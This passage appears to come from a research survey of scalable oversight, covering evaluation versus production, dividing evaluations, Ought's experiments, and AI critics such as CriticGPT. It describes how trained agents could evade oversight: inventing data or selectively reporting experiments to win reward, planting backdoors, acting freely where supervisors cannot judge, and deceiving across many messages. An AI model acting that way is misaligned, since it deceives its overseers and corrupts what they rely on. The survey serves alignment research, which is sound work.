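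In the analogy, the test φ never makes mistakes, but people do. Suppose a user wrongly approves 1% of bad outputs, with each mistake independent of the others. If the agent tries 100 different bad outputs during training, there is a 63% chance that the user approves at least one, and with 500 the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning then makes the approved behaviour more common.

Leike agrees that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he notes that someone can plant a back door in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this would miss an important flaw in the training code. He also asks whether code is easier to evaluate than to write when the reviewer is afraid to run it before reading it. Rewriting the program from scratch might then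 be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

∀y covers every objection, but a trained assistant raises only the objections it finds. In the shortest-trip example, finding a shorter trip may be as impractical as finding the shortest one. The user can check any flaw the assistant reports, but if it reports none, the plan may be sound or the assistant may have missed a flaw. In his 2023 talk, Leike said that users would very quickly reach tasks where they could not easily tell when to trust the assistant. An AI system might identify the tasks its supervisors could not yet evaluate better than they could, and act freely on those tasks, which he did not know how to prevent.

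### Not knowing what to check

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people often evaluate things badly because they do not know what to look for. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth (2020) imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works as promised, and he publishes the plans, which nobody can then withdraw. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in his request called for that information.

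In this story, the user correctly judged that the generator would produce cheap, clean power, but the evaluation was incomplete. Wentworth argues that the problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, because people most want its help with systems too complicated for them to understand, where the dangers are least obvious. He concludes that a system is not safe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions.

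One commenter objected that no tool is completely safe, and that accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen. Another thought the scenario was about misuse of a dangerous technology, since the model had done what the user asked. Wentworth had compared it to an aircraft with identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake until the designers put a small rubber wheel on its lever. Fixing such a problem once in the design removes a risk that users would otherwise face every time.

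Recursive reward modelling could in principle solve the problem in the fusion story. The model already had the information about the bomb, so an assistant trained to name the most serious weakness in a design could have raised the danger unprompted. This would work only if developers rewarded the assistant for raising concerns that nobody had mentioned, and the user could confirm them. Whether a generator could become a bomb is a technical question, so the user would probably need more assistance to judge the answer. The method does not help if neither the user nor any of the agents identifies the danger.

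Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument to ordinary delegation. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he had not noticed and that would have been worth the cost to him to fix. Buyers cannot see these faults, so manufacturers have little incentive to fix them. He and Christiano had argued at length about one example, single-hose portable air conditioners. Wentworth thinks that AI systems doing alignment research would produce work with similarly hidden faults, and he expects recursion to multiply the problems of delegation.

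Some of the disagreement is about what would follow if evaluation were easier. A commenter pointed out that a buyer may have only an hour to choose a refrigerator, while a serious study of its faults would take weeks. The buyer can still end up much better off buying one than building one. Wentworth's examples are strong evidence that evaluation is often incomplete, but they do not show that it is harder than production. For AI oversight, though, incomplete evaluation may still cause serious trouble, because training can push an agent towards the faults that its evaluators miss.

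Commenters also discussed whether the analogy with NP applies to everyday decisions. One argued that it does not, because nobody can write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator best serves a person's long-term values. Another replied that choosing a refrigerator is not even a problem in the mathematical sense. Some problems outside NP are easy to state and could be solved with enough computing power, but nobody can describe a computation that would determine which refrigerator to choose.

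### Leike's case from everyday life

Leike thinks evaluation is easier than production in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives similar examples, such as a sudoku puzzle and a website like Instagram. Engineers take years to build such a website, but other people can quickly see that it works. How easy it is to check depends on what the user wants to know. A few minutes of clicking can show that the pages load, but not that the site protects its users' data.

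Leike also accepts that consumers judge some products badly. Nutritional supplements often lack their claimed benefits or contain contaminants, because buyers cannot tell without laboratory equipment.

Leike's best data come from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had two committees review some of the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, roughly the conference's usual acceptance rate, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time. The reviewers clearly picked up some real differences between papers with about a hundredth of the work. But they were not necessarily right when they agreed, since two committees can make the same mistakes. Leike limits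 his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

### A checked proof and a long-range plan

The assumption is most likely to hold in mathematics. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page AI-generated paper that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The paper proves that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and that no method can do fundamentally better. It came with a partial formalisation for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and results it has already checked.

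Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, independently rebuilt the 592 modules of the Lean proof and ran them through two separate checking programs, both of which accepted the proof. The audit was available by 5 December, less than two weeks after the paper came out. Confirming that the proof was valid did not require understanding how the AI had found it.

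The paper's central claim covers every possible method of multiplying matrices, and no one could test them one at a time. A computer can instead check a single finite proof. Leike and colleagues hoped explanations would do the same for yes-or-no questions. It works here because mathematicians agree on exactly what counts as a valid proof.

People still had to confirm that the formal statement in Lean meant what readers thought it meant. OpenAI's Lean code, for instance, covered one kind of network but not general logic circuits, so *Go Check Yourself* proved the link between them separately. People also had to judge how important a result was. The new bound on circuit size was a step towards the matrix result, and according to Faisal, nobody at OpenAI noticed what the model had achieved until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. People also want to understand why a method works. In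 October, OpenAI had published the multiplication algorithm without the proof that nothing could beat it, and Shpilka (2026) wrote an account of it for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

An agent might instead propose a pension reform meant to last forty years. Assistants can check the arithmetic, compare the population forecasts with official figures and look up how similar reforms turned out elsewhere. Nobody can yet check whether workers will respond by saving less, or whether a later government will spend the fund on something else. An explanation lets the user judge the agent's reasoning, but the plan's success also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

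Waiting to see how the plan turns out would not solve the problem, because training needs many judgements and each would take decades. By then, wars, migration and other policies would also have affected the result, so even in hindsight the user might not know whether the plan was good. Judging the plan by its first few years would be quicker, but early satisfaction can be misleading, as with the shopping assistants that had almost identical early ratings and very different later ones. In 2023, Leike himself gave economic policy as an example of something that people may have no good system for evaluating.

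### Evaluating alignment research

Leike most wants the assumption to hold for research on AI alignment. If people can evaluate this research more easily than they can do it, AI systems could do most of the work while people check the results. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked how this would work when researchers disagree about what good alignment research is. Leike took the disagreement as evidence that the field was young and the problem hard. He still thought recognising a good idea in a paper was much easier than coming up with one, though he added that evaluation was not easy.

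Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who found a solution could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to rediscover it. This is a good reason to hope that the assumption holds, but little evidence that it does. Human researchers are also rarely trained, as an AI system can be, by being rewarded for whatever their reviewers approve.

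*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) summarises the opposing worry, which it attributes to Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The worry is that people want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so they may reward it for repeating their mistakes. On this view, grading the research is somewhat easier than doing it, but perhaps not by much. The post points to how confused people were in 2021 by the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

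By January 2026, Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic about alignment as a whole. However, *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult tasks without a clear measure of success, despite focusing their scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike counts automated alignment research among these tasks, but says researchers can measure progress on many parts of it. For example, one AI system can try to provoke misbehaviour in another while a third grades the result.

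That leaves research taste, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing. Leike thinks researchers could partly make up for poor taste by having AI systems try many ideas and then replicating the most interesting findings. He also notes that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. But time is a poor measure of their importance, since a bad choice of question can waste all the work that follows. In 2022, Leike said that prioritising and finding better projects was probably the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment was in doubt. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines a plan in which people hand over main responsibility for research once AI agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. To know when agents have reached that point, people would also have to evaluate the agents' research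 taste.

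## Dividing an evaluation into parts

Before assistants can help with an evaluation, someone has to decide which questions they will answer. Leike and colleagues require each sub-task to be simpler than the task of the agent under evaluation. The sub-tasks also have to cover every aspect of the outcome that matters, and the user has to combine the assistants' reports into one judgement. Even if evaluation is always easier than production, that only makes the sub-tasks simpler. They could still leave out an important question, or the user could combine correct answers into a wrong judgement.

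### What happens to an aspect nobody checks

Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects an aspect of the outcome, the new agent "might optimize it in an arbitrary (i.e. undesirable) direction". They give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Suppose three assistants score the paper out of ten for statistics, clarity and novelty, and the reward is the average, but nobody checks that the data exist.

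If the agent runs a small, honest study with a messy result, the paper might score 6, 8 and 7, an average of 7. The agent could instead invent data with a large sample and a clean effect, which is also easier to write up. It could also choose a surprising finding, because the finding doesn't have to be true. The invented paper would score 9 on all three.

None of the assistants has made a mistake. The calculations are right for the numbers in the paper, the prose is clear, and nobody has published the finding before. More capable assistants would give the same scores.

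Suppose the starting model invents its data in 1% of papers. The idealised formula used earlier for pleasing wrong answers, in which a larger β means that training favours reward more strongly, gives the share after training. The share of papers with invented data rises to 7% at β = 1, 80% at β = 3 and over 99% at β = 5.

An omission is this harmful when neglecting the unchecked aspect makes it easier to score well on the others. If honest and invented papers earned the same reward, the share would stay at 1%. Harmful omissions are probably common, because many of the things people care about take effort or rule out attractive results, as using real data does.

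Leike and colleagues' list for this task includes whether the agent ran the experiments correctly. An assistant with access to the experiment logs could catch the invented data. But the agent could then run twenty real experiments on effects that don't exist and report only the most impressive result. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one experiment will appear to have worked. The data would be real and the analysis correct, so the user would also need to ask whether the paper leaves out any experiments.

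### Searching for omissions

Leike and colleagues hope to solve this with recursive reward modelling itself. One agent, A2, proposes how to divide the evaluation, and another, A1, suggests aspects that the proposal omits. If A1 points out that nobody checks whether the data exist, almost any user will see that this matters, even one who would never have thought of it. The user can also reuse a good division for every paper the agent writes, so it makes sense to spend far longer on the division than on any one paper.

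This partly moves the problem to A1, which may also overlook something. The user trains A1 by rewarding suggestions that seem important, so A1 gets no reward for pointing out an omission whose importance the user can't see. If both agents are copies of one model, they will probably overlook many of the same things. Still, the only omissions left are those that A1 fails to raise or the user fails to appreciate, which should be far fewer than the user would have forgotten alone.

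Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a proposed division by its real-world results. If another laboratory repeats a random sample of the agent's experiments, many fabricated findings will fail to replicate, even if nobody listed fabrication as something to check. Waiting for real-world results is slow and expensive for research papers, and it can't help a user who has to judge a forty-year pension plan now.

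An experiment by the research organisation Ought gives some idea of how well people notice missing evidence. Ought worked on factored cognition, which aims to break complex thinking into small pieces that are easier to check and automate. Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews this way. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and argued for the claim with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges then saw one step each, and decided either whether the quotations supported a sub-claim or whether the sub-claims, if true, supported the main claim.

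In one analysis, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but none connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history.

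The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and nothing in the review could be quoted to show what it left out. Ought proposed letting the critic make claims as well, but had not yet tested this. The result is a good reason to assign someone specifically to look for omissions, and to let them describe what they find in their own words.

### Combining the verdicts

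Averaging is a poor way to combine verdicts when a single flaw should disqualify the work. Suppose the user adds a check that the data exist, as one of ten equally weighted scores. The invented paper gets 0 on this check and 9 on each of the others, an average of 8.1. The honest paper gets 10 on this check and 7 on each of the others, an average of 7.3, so it ranks below the invented paper even though an assistant detected the fraud.

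Ought used a "weakest-link" rule instead, under which a claim fails if any step in its argument fails. This would reject the invented paper, but it also makes good work easy to reject. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a sound argument passes 66% of the time if it has four steps and only 12% of the time if it has twenty.

Ought's results show a similar trade-off. The arguments with sub-claims averaged about four steps. At the best setting, only one of 25 false claims passed, but only 10 of 24 true ones did. Accuracy was 69%, while judges who saw a claim without any argument performed at chance. The researchers chose this setting after seeing the data, and it effectively let the most sceptical judge decide each step. Under a setting based on the median judge, 40% of the claims that passed were false. Adding sub-claims also did not clearly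 improve on showing judges the quotations alone. This is some evidence that people can evaluate an argument in pieces, but the method was fragile even for texts of about a page.

Combining verdicts is harder when they can be wrong for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten research papers, each providing evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The reader does not know that all ten rely on the same assumption about how such systems work.

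Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong when it is, that chance is at least one in ten. A user who treats the errors as independent could therefore assess every paper's reliability correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

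Assistants in recursive reward modelling are likely to have this problem, because they may share training data or even be copies of one model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing oversight methods, including recursive reward modelling, have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. An agent could select a few key papers for people to study, but they would then have to trust its selection. The paper also mentions a technique from safety engineering, in which analysts map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This helps with known connections, but it will miss shared assumptions that nobody has noticed.

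Some sub-tasks will also be matters of judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is to whether a new system is scheming, even though this is only one part of a safety assessment. The paper concludes that dividing the assessment still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but leaves open how often this is true of alignment research.

### Summarising whole books

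A team at OpenAI managed by Leike and Christiano carried out an early large demonstration of recursive human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, far fewer than a novel contains.

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context when there was room for them. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, and the model summarised each group. This left about 20 summaries, which the model usually condensed in two more rounds. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. It first learned to imitate summaries written by people, then to score well on a reward model fitted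 to people's comparisons of summaries.

The human labellers compared summaries only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, in total more than 50 times as long as one of the divided tasks.

To test the results, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, all published too late to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. For the best model, over 5% of summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were much better on average.

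Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because they contained mistakes from every level. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like a list of events. Other errors came directly from the division:

- In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he wanted "her hand in marriage".
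- A story can build up love or resentment through small details across many chapters. If each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, a central theme of the book disappears before the model writes the final summary.

More training at the higher levels did not help. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained at every level, and the last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, which may have weakened the training signal. The researchers could not explain the decline or rule out a bug.

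Wu and colleagues divided both the task and its evaluation. They say their method counts as recursive reward modelling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher-level ones. Under the 2018 proposal, which divides only the evaluation, the agent could have read the whole book.

That would have let the model understand the invitation to dance, but a labeller who had read only the passage would probably still accept "her hand in marriage", and might mark down a summary that mentioned a dance, since the passage doesn't. Training on those judgements would then push a well-informed agent towards the mistake.

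Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when needed, but decided against it because of the model's short context and the extra complexity. Access to the text would help when a summary is confusing or contradicts itself. It would help less here, because a marriage proposal is plausible in a Jane Austen novel and labellers would have no reason to check it.

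### Specifying a website through small choices

A user can also divide the work of explaining what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. The system turns the user's request into a tree of topics under five headings, such as core functions and business rules. For each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can answer that they don't care or don't know. It then updates the rest of the tree before moving to the next topic. At the end, it writes a full requirements document.

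The main test had 37 cases. For each one, a language model wrote a target document based on a real website. Another model played a non-expert user who wanted what the target described, and a third scored the finished document by the share of the target's requirements that it met. The researchers compared the tree with ordinary dialogue and with coding tools that worked from the initial request alone:

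| Model writing the document | Initial request only | Ordinary dialogue | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, compares the tree with ordinary dialogue for Gemini, which did worse with dialogue than without it. Compared with the better alternative for each model, the improvement is 33% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and less than 4% for Claude.

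Only one person, a hired non-expert, tried the system, working on ten cases with GPT-5. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but the paper reports no comparison with ordinary dialogue. The researchers also supplied the requirements that the person worked from.

The simulated users had a complete target document to consult, while real users often work out what they want as they go along. To check the simulation, Zhou and colleagues had human annotators answer 272 of the system's questions on a user's behalf. The annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. When they agreed, the simulator gave the same answer 68% of the time. The researchers could not use GPT-5 or Claude to simulate users because neither would answer that it didn't know or didn't care.

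Real users may also leave decisions to the system. In one published exchange, the hired non-expert answered two of three questions with "recommended". This is sensible for someone with no opinion about how to measure a website's speed, but the model then makes the choice. The resulting document also lacked two features that were in the target: a way for other programs to access the data and a command-line tool. A non-expert choosing from a list is unlikely to ask for features like these unless one of the options mentions them.

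Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask the questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. But scores fell under two of the three headings left out of training, for example from 0.524 to 0.496 for business rules. The falls were small, and they disappeared when GPT-5 wrote the documents and updated the tree. However, such a reward does little to encourage questions about things that matter but that users don't yet know they should care about. The researchers also warn that the system may amplify early misunderstandings, because each answer affects the questions that follow.

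### Properties of the whole

Some properties of a text are not visible in any one part of it. Ought gives the example of a paragraph about a film's heroine, who puts up with one small humiliation after another. No single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive, which a judge who saw one sentence at a time would miss.

Deception is the most worrying case for AI oversight. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found that delegating sub-tasks to human raters did not improve results on three deception-detection datasets. The AI model that divided up the conversations wrote questions about their subject matter, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as the evaluation objective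 disappearing at the decomposition step. The list of sub-questions was again incomplete, so a better division might fix the problem.

Evaluators can detect some kinds of deception piece by piece if they ask the right questions. Suppose an AI financial adviser secretly favours one company, and recommends its products 60% of the time when an honest adviser would do so 50% of the time. A single recommendation is almost no evidence of bias. But if 240 of 400 recommendations are for that company, the record is about 3,000 times as likely under the biased adviser as under the honest one. An assistant can record each recommendation separately, and the user only has to count them.

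Other deceptions are visible only when parts are read together. An agent might tell a customer that it has no access to their account, and then mention the balance thirty messages later. Each message looks fine alone. Checking every pair of messages in a 40-message conversation takes 780 comparisons, and checking every group of three takes 9,880. If the agent misleads the customer through a dozen true but carefully selected statements, an evaluator may need to see all twelve together.

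Recursive reward modelling allows an assistant to read the whole conversation and report on one aspect of it, so the context isn't lost. The user can check a report of deception by reading the messages it cites, but can't confirm a report of no deception without reading the whole conversation.

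## AI-written critiques as help for evaluators

A critique describes in writing a specific flaw in an output, so the evaluator knows where to look. Researchers have built and measured critics, the models that write critiques, more directly than any other kind of assistant. Using a critic to help a person judge another model's output amounts to one level of recursive reward modelling. It relies on the assumption that recognising a real flaw is easier than finding one.

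### Critiques of summaries

The first large test came from OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. One story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

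A single model learned five tasks by imitating examples that hired labellers wrote: writing summaries, predicting whether a summary had a flaw, describing a flaw, predicting whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revising a summary in response to a critique. This setup is the joint version of the 2018 proposal, in which the assistant and the agent share parameters. The researchers chose it so that the critic would be exactly as capable as the model it criticised.

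In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing their best, and one in which the same person deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. For each summary, one labeller worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

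Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws than those working alone, in about the same time. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted labellers also found more major and critical ones.

These figures alone could mean that labellers accepted whatever the model suggested, especially since they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. The misleading summaries are a better test, because their writers had recorded the flaws they planted. Labellers found 27% of these flaws without assistance and 45% with it. The writers also considered 73% of the labellers' other unassisted critiques valid, and 71% of the assisted ones. So the assisted labellers found more real flaws without a noticeably higher share of mistakes. But they still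 missed more than half of the planted flaws, even with up to eight critiques to read.

The result was weaker for comparisons, which RLHF usually relies on. Saunders and colleagues had first asked people to compare summaries, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by humans made a single person significantly more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were small enough to be noise. The team moved to flaw-finding partly because it expected the effect to be easiest to measure on that task. It never trained a summariser on the assisted judgements, so the experiment does not show that finding more flaws leads to better summaries.

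Critiques could help only a little on this task, because a person needs at most about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. Human critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's.

### Larger models

A larger model should write better critiques, but its summaries should also have fewer and subtler flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability, each criticising its own work. Labellers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with under 15% for the weakest models. The larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the smaller ones.

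This trend is encouraging for recursive reward modelling, which needs assistants to keep up with the agents they help evaluate. However, results on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, were less consistent. The researchers had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning. Their models had been trained only to imitate human examples, not to write summaries that would get past a critic.

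### Detecting a flaw without describing it

A critic helps only with flaws it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities of the same model: generating an answer, discriminating between good and flawed answers, and critiquing. Suppose the model is asked for 505,579 + 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. It can discriminate by outputting only that the answer is wrong, but to critique the answer it has to state that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.

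The researchers put the three abilities on one scale by measuring the quality of the answer that each one yields:

- For generation, they took a single answer from the model.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and its own flaw detector chose between them.
- For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each, and a person chose between the answers by judging whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were.

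If a model's summaries are sound half the time, a perfect discriminator choosing between two of them finds a sound one whenever the pair contains one, which is 75% of the time. A person choosing with a critic's help might always recognise a valid critique, but the critic might be able to describe the flaw in only half of the flawed summaries. When one summary is sound and the other flawed, this person rejects the flawed one if the critic describes its flaw and otherwise has to guess, so they choose correctly 75% of the time. Over all pairs, they end up with a sound summary 62.5% of the time.

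| Ability | Sound summaries in the example |
|---|---|
| Generating | 50% |
| Critiquing | 62.5% |
| Discriminating | 75% |

Critiquing improves on a single summary by 12.5 points. The model's flaw detector could have added another 12.5 points, but the person never benefits from what it detects.

In the real summarisation experiment, discriminating also beat critiquing, by about the same margin from the smallest model to the largest. Showing the person eight critiques instead of one improved their choices, but those choices still seemed worse than the discriminator's. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, however, critiquing did better than discriminating, probably because each critique was checked against an answer key, while the discriminator relied on its own prediction.

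OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The models need not be hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes, and so predict a flaw without locating one. People can similarly tell cats from dogs without being able to explain how. In other cases, the model may have the relevant information but not have learned to express it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

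The gap may matter more for training than the explanation for it, because an agent rewarded for outputs that receive no convincing critique gains nothing from avoiding flaws the critic cannot describe.

Developers could instead use the discriminator's score as the reward, but the discriminator learned from human labels. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered, so labellers would mark the vulnerable code as safe and the discriminator would learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a person could then confirm it. This possibility is the main reason to keep working on critiques even where discriminators currently score higher.

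*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) turned signs of uncertainty inside a software-operating agent into specific written critiques. A simulated user gave the agent deliberately ambiguous instructions. A generic warning stopped many unfounded actions, but it also blocked some good ones and left the agent retrying without information about what was wrong. On familiar kinds of task, specific critiques raised precision slightly further, from 66.1% to 69.8%, and let the agent complete more of what the user wanted. These results show that describing a flaw can be more useful than giving a generic warning. However, the critiques went only to the agent, so the results don't show whether a human evaluator could have judged them.

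### Bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that this was insecure, partly because a folder with a similar name would also pass. A programmer who missed the problem can confirm it in seconds by thinking of a folder called /safedir2.

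McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

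Inserting bugs into code makes it easier to train an AI critic, whose work is hard to judge. A contractor who reads a critique of unfamiliar code may not know whether its claims are true or what it has left out. If they inserted a bug themselves, they know at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code than about critiques of code with inserted bugs, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

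CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, though McAleese and colleagues note that better human reviewers surely exist. Contractors preferred AI models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. Their paper reports 63% for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the 63% as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's.

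CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so much more often than people. The two tendencies go together, because a critique with more comments is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. The team controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + m × number of comments

Suppose a critique with two comments has a predicted quality of 1.0 and one with five comments has 0.4. With m = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique scores higher, but with m = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. A developer can therefore adjust m to catch more real bugs or report fewer invented ones without retraining the critic.

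Nobody knew which setting would be best for training, and testing them would have meant running the whole RLHF process separately for each one, which was too expensive. The team instead assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better models. The paper acknowledges that this assumption could fail, since a critic might remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

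A person can filter out some of the false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. For a given rate of invented problems, the teams did better than the model alone at any setting. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count this as a study in which the human-AI team did not outperform the AI alone. That is accurate for finding bugs, where the people added little. Filtering also depends on people recognising false alarms, and OpenAI reported that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about invented bugs. Other experiments have found that help can make people defer to the AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assisted raters corrected fewer of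 the AI's errors, although that help did not consist of critiques.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read its critique and looked at the answer again. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers such a low rating only 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because contractors saw critiques only for answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some may have accepted a criticism that was wrong. Still, it is useful to find bad answers that people have already approved.

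McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling and do not know whether further steps would work. Their code samples were short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines.

### Critiques of critiques

If people struggle to judge a critique, another critic could criticise it, but this helps only if the second critique is easier to judge than the first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations.

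Some participants answered the questions and explained their reasoning. Others received two such answers, compared them in a written critique, and gave their own answer. At the next stage, participants received the two original answers and two critiques, and gave an answer. For two of the five examinations, the researchers added a stage that also included critiques of the critiques.

When people did all the work, accuracy rose at every stage. In school mathematics, it was 66% for the original answers, 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But participants at the later stages could draw on more people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among people who put in the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by 4.0 percentage points in mathematics, 2.6 in figure reasoning, and about one point or less in the other three examinations.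 Each examination had 64 questions, so one question was worth 1.6 points and the advantage over voting was between zero and three questions.

The researchers then gave the participants harder questions, along with answers and critiques from two AI models of different sizes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions and model | AI's own answers | People alone | People judging AI answers | People judging AI critiques | People judging AI critiques of critiques |
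|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
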